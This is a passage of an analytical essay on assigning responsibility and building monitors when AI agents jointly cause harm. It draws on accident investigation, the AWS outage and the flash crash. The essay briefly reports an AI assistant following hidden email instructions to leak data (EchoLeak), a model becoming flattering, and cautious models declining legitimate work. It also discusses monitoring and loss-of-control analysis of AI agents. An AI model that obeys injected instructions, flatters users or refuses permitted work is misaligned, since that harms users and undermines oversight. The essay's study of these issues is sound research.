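The researchers then asked models to rank the suspect steps, and compared the ranking with the number of experts who had marked each step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. That may be partly true, but a ranking gets credit for being roughly right, so these scores do not show that a model can reliably pick out one culprit.

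Incomplete records also make the responsible agent harder to find. The Who&When logs show what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to settle reliably. They collected 220 failures from three systems with complete records, including every instruction and input. With only the agents' outputs, their main method found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With full records, it found the right agent in 66% and the right step in 30%. Rerunning the system raised step accuracy to 33% but hardly changed agent accuracy.

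Zhang and colleagues' experts agreed fairly well before any discussion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step. But Chen and colleagues define the cause differently, as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Both definitions are sensible, but they can lead to different agents being blamed for the same failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting the invention would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then.

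### A log with no mistake in it

All these definitions require a decisive step, and most require that step to be a mistake. In the four-agent example, every agent stayed within its limit, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition there is no mistake to correct and no responsible agent.

Software may name a responsible agent even when no agent made an error. *CoLFA* (2026), one of the newest methods, has a model assess whether each action was an error, given the agent's task and what it knew at the time. None of the four agents' actions should count as an error, but the method must still select a step. Du and Chen (2026) found in *Audita* that models acting as judges always named someone responsible, even for incidents designed to be accidents.

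An investigator could relax the definition to count any change that would have saved the server, even if it doesn't correct a mistake. The answer then depends on the method and on the order in which the agents started. The replay row in the table assumes that each agent would have sent nothing half of the time if it had decided again.

| Rule | Started in the order A, B, C, D | Started in the order D, C, B, A |
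|---|---|---|
| Earliest agent whose silence would have saved the server | A | B |
| Agent that made failure inevitable | C | A |
| Last agent for which replay makes a difference | C | A |
| Smallest repair | A or B | A or B |

If the agents were fixed programs that always sent the same traffic, replay would change nothing and so reveal no cause. Under the half-the-time assumption, Shah's Shapley estimate would be about 35 percentage points each for A and B and 6 each for C and D.

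Stopping an agent completely is an odd correction when it was doing its job, but slowing a single agent to 25 requests a second would not have saved the server. When a failure has several joint causes, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the correction that reduces the failure most. But none of the four possible corrections reduces the loss, so they all tie at zero. If we measure the failure by excess traffic instead, A and B tie. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also looks for one decisive cause, and that they have not tested it on failures that build up from many small deviations.

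Sharma's results suggest that the software could also change things other than the agents. If it can vary the cap, it will find the lower cap that would have kept the server up with all four agents running.

### One team's failure and other people's losses

The benchmarks test a narrower problem than finding who is responsible for a collective harm. In Who&When, the agents belong to one team, take turns, share a goal and leave a single log. The task has a right answer, so everyone can tell that it failed. The four booking agents have different owners, act at the same time and do not share a log. One of them could finish its task just before the server goes down, and its deployer would have no failure to investigate. High scores on these benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence that software can find who is responsible when agents harm outsiders.

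*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many reasonable actions with no decisive step. Better records can help when information is missing or the decisive step is hard to spot. But when causation is diffuse, the paper's framework attributes the harm only to the whole set of agents.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studies events closer to this kind of harm, including market crashes, soaring inflation and group polarisation on social networks. In its simulations, agents act simultaneously and no shared task has failed. The software replaces some actions with safe ones, reruns the simulation, and uses the Shapley value to divide the final level of risk among all the actions. In the simulated financial market, a few agents with short-term strategies drove the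 extreme swings, and trading in particular indices contributed most of the risk.

Before the software runs, experts have to decide what counts as a safe action and how to measure risk, and the choice of measure determines much of the result. Suppose the safe action on the booking server is to send nothing. If risk means total traffic, each agent's score is the traffic it sent, which amounts to charging by volume. If risk means the cost of the outage, the shares are again $50,000 each for A and B and $10,000 each for C and D.

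Du and Chen designed Audita for disputes between companies, where each has a reason to doubt the others' logs. Agents sign their messages, and the system stores them in a shared record that nobody can quietly alter. After an incident, it works in four stages:

1. It sets aside commands whose effects never reached the harm.
2. It gives the remaining agents a degree of responsibility, using Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause.
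3. It runs the incident again to check that removing each reported cause would have made the harm less likely.
4. It reports separately which duties each agent had, whether it broke them, whether the breach made a difference, and what the harm cost.

The four booking agents would get the same degrees as before, 1 for A and B and 1/2 for C and D. Nobody broke a duty, so the system would find nobody culpable. This describes what happened more faithfully than naming a single agent would, but it doesn't settle who pays the $120,000 bill.

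Du and Chen's exact checks require software that behaves identically when run again, which commercial AI services often do not. Du and Chen also assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and acknowledge that their system cannot detect effects that pass through a shared environment. It would therefore miss that A's traffic slowed the server and caused the other three agents to send their requests again.

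## What do accident investigators look for when no part broke?

A chemical plant in England once had an accident in which every part worked. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. Engineers had told the programmers that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, just after catalyst had gone in and the computer had begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

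*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) uses this case to argue that looking for the broken part is often the wrong way to investigate. A more reliable computer or sensor would not have prevented the accident. The plant needed a rule requiring the computer to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was a much larger accident of the same kind. The programs were ordinary automation, not AI, but like the booking agents, they acted independently on something they shared.

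According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find it through DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently, so that the service can cope if one of them has problems. On the night of 19 October, this happened:

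1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began updating addresses. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
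4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
5. Every machine listed under that address vanished from the address book, and the records were in such a muddle that no Enactor could update them.

The disruption began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon, about 14 and a half hours after it began.

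Most of that time was spent restoring services that depended on DynamoDB. One of them, EC2, rents out virtual computers. Its management program has to check in with every physical server every few minutes, and these checks failed while DynamoDB was down. When the database came back, the program had so many servers to re-register that registrations expired before it could finish them, which added work to the queue. Engineers had no set procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they started limiting new work and restarting the machines the program ran on, and by 5:28 the program had registered every server.

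A second backlog then built up in the system that connects new virtual computers to the network, and took until 10:36 to clear. Automatic health checks made matters worse by taking new machines out of service when they had no working connection yet, then putting them back when the next test succeeded. This switching overloaded the health checks, and the overload set off an automatic response that removed more capacity. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36.

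AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing flaw and add protection against incorrect plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove, to test EC2's recovery process, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. Most of these changes would not have stopped the two Enactors from wiping the addresses, but they could make a similar outage much shorter.

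### Complexity and gradual drift

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents like this however careful people are, because the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, says the theory treats accidents as unwanted but inevitable.

The AWS outage fits this description. AWS ran three Enactors as a safety measure, but doing so created the interaction that caused the outage. Leveson gives a similar example from NASA, which tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software in case one was faulty. All the software problems in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

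Perrow's theory is less helpful for the four-agent example, where the interaction is simple addition. It also gives engineers little idea of what to fix. The AWS outage may have been hard to foresee, but a second check just before each update would probably have prevented it.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen looked for causes in the years before an accident. In a passage Leveson quotes, he wrote that "the normal efforts of many actors" create the conditions for it. People under pressure to work faster and more cheaply make small savings that seem reasonable at the time, and the safety margin gradually shrinks. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers had cut staff, put off maintenance and stopped using the refrigeration system before the gas leak of 1984. A worker's mistake while washing pipes set off the leak, but Leveson argues that something else would eventually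 have done so.

The same thing could happen on the booking server. Suppose each of the four agents started at 20 requests a second, and their deployers gradually raised the rates to get faster results. At 25 requests a second each, the agents would reach the server's limit, and the next increase would bring it down. An investigator who blamed that increase would be blaming whichever deployer happened to go last. AWS has published too little about the history of its address system to show whether anything similar happened there.

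### Which control was missing?

Leveson's own theory is called STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system has constraints, such as opening the water valve before the catalyst valve, and someone or something has to enforce them. Leveson calls this the controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation. It needs four things:

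- a goal
- the power to affect the system
- a model of the system, including its current state
- feedback that keeps the model up to date

CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is a method of investigating accidents with STAMP. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what an investigator should find out about each part of the system: its safety responsibilities, what it did that was unsafe, the circumstances, and any errors in its model of the situation. AWS's findings are detailed enough for a partial CAST analysis, though AWS did not present them in this form.

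| Controller | Unsafe action | Reason | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Enactor | Replaced a new plan with an old one | Its only check was out of date | Check again before each update |
| Second Enactor | Deleted the plan in use | Its clean-up went by the plan's age | Never delete a plan in use |
| EC2's management program | Took on more work than it could finish | It had to re-register a huge number of servers | Limit the work in the queue |
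| AWS's engineers | Ran the system without these controls | Not public | Test long delays and plan for recovery |

Leveson described both of the Enactors' problems two decades earlier: a controller whose model is out of date, and two controllers acting on the same thing. On the second problem, Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where controllers overlapped in this way, although those areas were only a small part of the industry's work.

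Failure-attribution tools identify the component that caused a failure, so for this outage they would pick one Enactor or the other, even though each did what its designers had told it to do. Looking for the missing control instead leads us to the people responsible for the shared address system, who could have made it reject old plans and empty address lists.

On the booking server, the missing constraint is a cap of 100 requests a second on total traffic. C's deployer could not have enforced this cap, because it cannot see the other agents' traffic or slow them down. The server's operator can see every request, find out the server's limit, and turn requests away. Investigators would therefore look first at the operator, and at whoever set a limit of 40 requests per agent without limiting the number of agents. The Shapley value could not have identified them, because the calculation included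 only the four agents. A stock exchange is in a similar position to the server's operator when trading programs together cause a sudden fall in prices, as in the 2010 flash crash.

The deployers are still partly responsible if their agents added to the load by resending requests, since they could have told the agents to wait longer before trying again.

A weakness of this approach is that almost any accident can be blamed on a missing control in hindsight. An investigator can show that a limit on total traffic would have saved the server, but that alone doesn't show that a sensible operator would have thought of it, or paid for it, beforehand.

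### Overloads that outlast their trigger

EC2 remained stuck for about three hours after DynamoDB recovered. AWS called this "congestive collapse". Researchers call an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger has gone a "metastable failure", and *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) set out a general framework for studying such failures.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that fits the booking server if we divide its numbers by ten. The agents send 70 requests a second to a server that can handle 100. A brief disturbance reduces its capacity to 60. Some requests go unanswered, the agents send them again, and the traffic doubles to 140. When the disturbance ends, the server can handle 100 again, but it is now receiving 140, so requests still go unanswered and the agents keep resending them. Huang and colleagues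 count 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade as failures of this type.

A small design change can determine whether a system recovers from overload. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. If the program sending the requests gets no answer within five seconds, it tries again, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server was still overloaded half an hour later when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue had room for only 35.

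The longer queue does more harm because the server takes 15 seconds to process 150 requests. By the time it reaches a request, the sender has given up and sent another. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so the answers arrive in time. Some of the researchers worked at AWS, and they presented this analysis five months before the outage.

An investigator who looks only for the trigger of a metastable failure may find something minor that is already over. Whoever chose the queue length or the rule for resending requests may have had much more influence on how long the failure lasted. The AWS outage lasted 14 and a half hours, but DynamoDB's addresses were missing for only about two and a half of them.

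### If everyone contributed, who answers for it?

Leveson expects to find contributions to an accident at every level, from the equipment up to the regulator. Critics may worry that sharing blame this widely means nobody is held responsible. Each deployer could blame the server's operator, the operator could blame whoever set the limit, and so on.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes an analysis in which each controller has a responsibility, the authority to carry it out, and some way for others to hold it accountable. If several people each thought a task was someone else's, the investigator records this as a cause of the accident. Leveson lists such confusion among the causes of the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery.

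Investigators can identify how each group failed at its own job, instead of concluding that everyone was a little to blame. They did this after an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. The operators heated a reactor that was already too hot. Like everyone else, they believed that the two substances in it could not react with each other. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of one substance had since changed and nobody had tested it again. Managers had not trained the operators to restart the plant, and had left them to write their own instructions. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents.

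Focusing on components also creates problems in assigning blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this kind of safety engineering to AI, argues that many current approaches push responsibility for safety onto front-line developers or users of AI products.

The reply is most convincing within a single organisation. AWS owns the Planner, the Enactors and the address system, so it can decide who must enforce each constraint. Leveson describes a steel plant where a signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to fix it. Those departments at least had a common manager. Four deployers and a server operator may not have one, and an investigator cannot make any of them accept a new duty.

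The analysis also does not settle who should pay the $120,000. Leveson acknowledged in 2004 that STAMP would probably not be useful in lawsuits, because it does not assign blame to a particular person or group.

### Keeping blame out of the investigation

Investigators often separate learning from blame because people looking for someone to blame tend to stop once they find a suitable person. In 1995, an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot entered "R" in the flight computer instead of "ROZO". In the computer, "R" stood for a different radio beacon, and the plane turned towards the mountains. An investigator who stopped at pilot error would miss other facts needed to prevent the next crash. The pilot's chart identified the right beacon as "R", the computer did not show that its first match was not the nearest one, and the airline had not warned its pilots about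 duplicate names.

People are more likely to tell the truth when it will not be used to punish them. Many software companies therefore hold blameless reviews, in which staff explain what they did and what they knew at the time without fear of punishment for honest mistakes. US law offers a related protection in transport. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its view of the probable cause. The board's reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports.

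These protections can keep victims from using the most careful analysis of what happened to them, so they may have to pay experts to do the work again. When a company reviews its own accident, outsiders also have little power to press for answers. AWS has committed to publishing a summary of every major incident, covering its impact, the contributing factors and the fixes. The summary for October 2025 took only three days. But Gergely points out in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that it leaves out why the first Enactor was so slow and whether an Enactor had fallen far behind before. An earlier close call would matter for blame as well as for learning, since it would have given AWS reason to know of the danger.

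Software teams can easily overlook close calls. *Hazardous states and accidents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts these teams with aviation safety boards, which report on a plane that lands safely but with less than 30 minutes of fuel. By that standard, the operator of the booking server should investigate on the day traffic reaches 100, even if nothing goes wrong.

Du and Chen want the shared record in Audita to support both kinds of analysis, one that leaves out blame and one for courts and insurers. This could work for the messages that agents exchange, because software records them whether or not anyone cooperates. It is less likely to work for the reasons behind a decision, such as why someone chose a limit of 40 requests, because an investigator may be able to learn those only by asking people.

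### Investigating AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation to incidents that involve AI agents. They sort possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information available.
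- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The researchers do not assume that agents think as humans do.

They apply this to EchoLeak, a security flaw researchers discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and get the assistant to reveal private data. The code around the model failed to filter out the instructions (a system factor), the assistant had access to the attacker's email (a contextual factor), and it either mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised that they weren't one and followed them anyway (a cognitive error). Nobody outside Microsoft could tell which mistake it made, because the logs were not public.

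Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep full logs of their agents' inputs, reasoning and actions, and record changes to the system and the state of each tool before, during and after its use. They also want investigators to be able to rerun the same version of the agent. When they wrote this, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some Anthropic and OpenAI customers could arrange for nothing to be stored. The researchers add that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting and sharing what went wrong.

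The proposal can also cover failures in which each part seemed fine. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become too flattering. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself.

In the four-agent example, an investigator using this framework should find no cognitive errors, but could record the limit of 40 requests as a contextual factor. A's log would show the server slowing down but not why, because the other agents' traffic would be in other companies' logs. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a reporting framework from the OECD, an international economic organisation, includes a question about whether several interacting systems were involved. It is still unclear how a report should describe what each system contributed.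 They also point out that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, which leaves out close calls.

Safety engineers can also look for missing controls before anything goes wrong, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on the same theory as CAST. For each action a controller can take, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to take it, skip it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. AWS's clean-up was dangerous at that moment, and the first Enactor's update came too late.

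*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used STPA and two related methods to study an AI coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, based on public documents from real ones. It found four important tasks that had no named person or team to carry them out, including pausing or restricting the agent and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand the agent's use, but nobody who could reduce it. The real companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly.

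The researchers also noticed that code reviewers assess each change separately. So a series of acceptable changes could weaken the company's safeguards without any reviewer seeing the overall effect.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to look for hazards. The dangers it identifies include a model call that nobody logs and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

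Leveson, who helped to develop STPA, acknowledges that few scientific studies have compared it with older methods. In the comparison Leveson considers most useful, experts using an older method called HAZOP recommended 436 actions for a fertiliser plant but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other people working from the same documents would draw the system differently and find different hazards. This matters more when several companies are involved. An analyst working for the operator of the booking server might treat the server's limit as fixed and look for missing controls in the agents, while one for C's deployer would probably start with the server.

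## What can a monitor watch when no single action breaks a rule?

A monitor that checked the four booking agents one at a time would pass them all even as the server went down, because each stays within the limit of 40 requests a second. Checking each agent faster or more accurately would not help, because the overload comes from their combined 140 requests a second.

To prevent the outage, a monitor would have to measure that total and sound an alarm at some threshold below 100. It would also have to react in time. If the total rises by 5 requests per second each second, an alarm at 90 leaves two seconds before the server reaches its limit, so a monitor that reads the total every ten seconds could easily sound the alarm too late. Someone also needs the authority to turn requests away when the alarm sounds. This is a population-level monitor, because it measures the combined behaviour of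 many agents instead of checking each action.

Financial exchanges have used such monitors for decades. One of these monitors halted trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

That afternoon, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), later reconstructed what happened. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote their report at length:

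1. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a program began the sale. It aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. Fast trading firms and other buyers absorbed the first contracts. Some bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
3. The fast firms then traded heavily with one another. They bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Because the program set its pace by trading volume, this made it sell faster.
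4. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
5. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.

The Dow Jones index of leading shares lost about 1,000 points in less than five minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent, down from about $40.

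The fund had sold a similar number of contracts once in the previous year. That time its program took account of price and time, and people did some of the trading by hand. The sale took five hours, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes. The design may have been careless, but the sale became a crash only because of how other traders reacted. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

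Watching individual traders for odd behaviour would probably have given little warning. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, on 6 May and the three days before. The pattern did not change during the crash for the most active fast firms. The warning sign was that buyers were disappearing across the market.

### A rule-breaker, but perhaps not the cause

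In April 2015, London police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader whom American authorities accused of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted a fraud that ran from 2009 to 2014 and a separate count of spoofing on one day in March 2014. He had also spoofed on the day of the crash, and while one of his programs was active that day, its orders made up on average more than 20% of all sell orders. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in jail.

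Sarao's conviction did not settle what caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They think the fund's sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash, and that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause. If he was, they argue, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

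They acknowledge that nobody can rerun the day, and that some trading programs may have reacted to orders placed far from the market price. But if they are right, the market would have crashed that afternoon even if a perfect spoofing detector had caught Sarao.

### Do trading halts help?

The CME's automatic pause had everything a monitor on the booking server would need. It measured how far waiting orders would move the price if they went through. Its threshold was 6 index points, roughly half a percent, and it could stop trading without anyone's approval. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. An auction then set a new starting price.

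American stock markets had introduced their own halts after the crash of 1987, but the first required a 10% fall in the Dow, which lost only about 9% that day. Regulators soon added pauses for single shares, and in 2013 they introduced two lasting changes. Each share now has a band around its recent average price, and trading in the share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%.

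In a statement after the regulators' report, CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues are less certain. Published prices for a large index fund arrived later and later during the crash. Just after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began marking the late prices as delayed, and the market recovered. Traders may have come back because of the pause, because they could trust the prices again, or both.

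Halts could also make a fall worse. Traders who expect the market to close may hurry to sell while they can, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes if its main share index moved 5%, and closing the market for the day if it moved 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the second within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening.

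The American halts had a better test in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days as the Covid pandemic spread. The index did not go on to reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. This is weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without a halt. But it suggests China set its two thresholds too close together. An operator that cuts off booking agents at a known total might face a similar rush if the agents' deployers send requests early to beat the cutoff.

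The regulators also wanted better records. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. E-minis trade on one exchange, which could identify every account, but shares trade in many places that had no common record. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order from when a customer places it until it is filled or cancelled. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

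### Policies about the whole job

Companies that use AI agents also have limits on totals. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. In one day it makes three purchases of $90, which each pass the check on single purchases but together come to $270. This is a compositional policy violation, a job in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the company's policy. The paper describes four types, and each requires a monitor to compare different things. Its other examples come from insurance.

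| Type | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Three $90 purchases break a daily limit of $250 | The running total and the limit |
| Threshold laundering | A manager must review past losses above $250,000. The check sees $210,000, then a late document adds $75,000 | The final figure and the threshold |
| Authority creep | Three problems in an application require a senior review. There are four, but separate steps each dismiss one until only one is left | The original problems and the final count |
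| Context collapse | A series of accurate summaries drops four of five important facts before a reviewer reads the file | The final file and the original documents |

The booking server is closest to the first type, but nobody has set a limit on the total there, whereas the company has a daily limit that nothing enforces. A monitor can enforce a collective limit only after someone has decided what it should be.

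Authority creep also shows why naming a culprit can be arbitrary. The step that takes the count from three to two appears to prevent the review, but a different step would have done so if the order had been different. The results of several of the methods for finding a responsible agent likewise depend on the starting order of the booking agents.

Kurady and colleagues have not tested their proposed detector, and they acknowledge its limits. It cannot recover evidence that an earlier step deleted. It must also repeat some judgements, such as whether a discrepancy is serious enough to count. If the detector and the agent that made the original judgement use similar language models, they may make the same mistake.

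### Agents that know only their own department's rules

Sometimes the missing information is a rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, imagine a research department with a secret project called Titan. The department's agent records in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in Titan. The marketing agent reads the log and drafts an email telling customers about the fix. It does not know that the name "Titan" is confidential, because only the research department has that information.

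Wu and Gong tested eight models on 160 risky cases of this general kind, telling each agent only the rules its own department would know. Claude Opus 4.6 broke company policy in 14% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22%, GPT-5.4 in 84% and GPT-5.4-mini in 98%. Newer models have since replaced these, but even a more capable model cannot look up a rule it has no access to. The more cautious models did better by declining to act, which can also leave legitimate work undone.

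The researchers then added a checking program beside each agent. When information leaves a department, the program attaches a label that stays with the information even if another agent rewrites the text. Before the marketing agent sends its email, its checker queries the research department's checker to find out whether information about this project may go outside the company. It may not, so the email isn't sent. With these checks, violations fell to between 3% and 6% for every model.

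That is a large improvement, though Wu and Gong designed both the test and the system that passed it. Their cases also include forged credentials and obvious leaks, so the violation rates cover more than innocent mistakes. The checks can enforce only rules that a department has already written in a form the software can read.

### Comparing behaviour with a forecast

Both of these approaches need to know in advance which limit or rule matters. At Santander, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a more general warning sign, a statistic for a whole population of agents:

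M2 = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of proportions are, in this case the mix of decisions the agents actually make and the mix the bank expected. M2 is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. If a bank expects its agents to approve half of all applications and they approve 70%, M2 is still about 0.97, so the alarm threshold has to be close to 1.

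To test it, the researchers simulated agents choosing among eight kinds of action, one of them forbidden. In half of the 200 runs, behaviour drifted in two stages. The mix of permitted actions changed first, and the forbidden one became common only later. M2 typically gave 65 steps of warning before the violation became visible, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted forbidden actions. But the researchers had built a 70-step first stage into every drifting run, so a monitor that detected any change was almost certain to give an earlier warning. They acknowledge that the result applies only to drift of this kind.

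M2 measures proportions, so it could also miss an overload of the booking server. If all the agents doubled their traffic and kept sending the same mix of requests, M2 would not change. It could warn of the overload only if someone had set it up to track how often total traffic was high.

In the lending simulation, a monitor tracked the gap in approval rates between groups of applicants. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 percentage points, the system reduced some agents' authority and corrected the drift. This held the gap at 5.2 points, compared with 41 without intervention. The simulated monitor could measure the gap exactly, but a real one would have to work with delays and uncertain data about which group each applicant belongs to.

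### What the records must show

A monitor can add up agents' actions only if it can tell which agent did what. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. They also want a log that nobody can alter without being detected. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would add a register of each agent's purpose and permissions, and a map of which agents share data, tools or models.

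When one agent passes work to another, the record needs to include both what the first agent received and what it passed on. Otherwise, an investigator reading the insurance file could not tell that a summary had kept the size of a past loss but dropped the words "under investigation".

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides some of the technical groundwork. It gives a request an identifier that stays with it from one service to the next, and its conventions for AI include standard names for details such as the agent, the model and the tools it used. This helps with following one job through a company. But the booking agents' requests belong to separate jobs, so someone would have to combine the records by server and time to see the total.

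The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre has proposed a project on identifying agents and controlling what they can access. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues see the initiative as part of a wider move towards monitoring agents while they work and making their actions traceable. Common standards would help most where agents from different companies interact, because each company can already choose a format for its own logs.

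More detailed records also put more private information at risk. The operator of the booking server needs only a count of requests, which it already has. Detecting context collapse requires keeping the original documents, which may contain many personal details. Wu and Gong warn that although their checkers share only yes-or-no answers, many answers together could reveal what a department wanted to hide. The Consolidated Audit Trail raised similar worries, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to it.

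### False alarms

In the drift simulation, the researchers set both monitors to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of normal runs. Even at that rate, most alarms could be false if real drift is rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 involve real drift and a monitor catches them all, it could also raise about 50 false alarms among the other 990, so five out of six alarms would be false.

An operator can tolerate false alarms if the first response is mild. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with higher charges or lower rate limits for particular fast-moving agents, and pausing all non-essential activity only as a last resort. People would then investigate the alarm and, if it was false, follow a safe procedure for restarting the agents. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want trials to measure how often a system restricts agents unnecessarily and how much business is lost as a result. Neither proposal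 has data from real use.

### Whom should the monitor slow down?

On the booking server, a monitor has to remove 40 of the 140 requests a second, though all four deployers can say they kept to the limit. It can share the remaining 100 among them in several ways.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for everyone | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Same percentage cut | 28.6 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
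| First come, first served, in the order A, B, C, D | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
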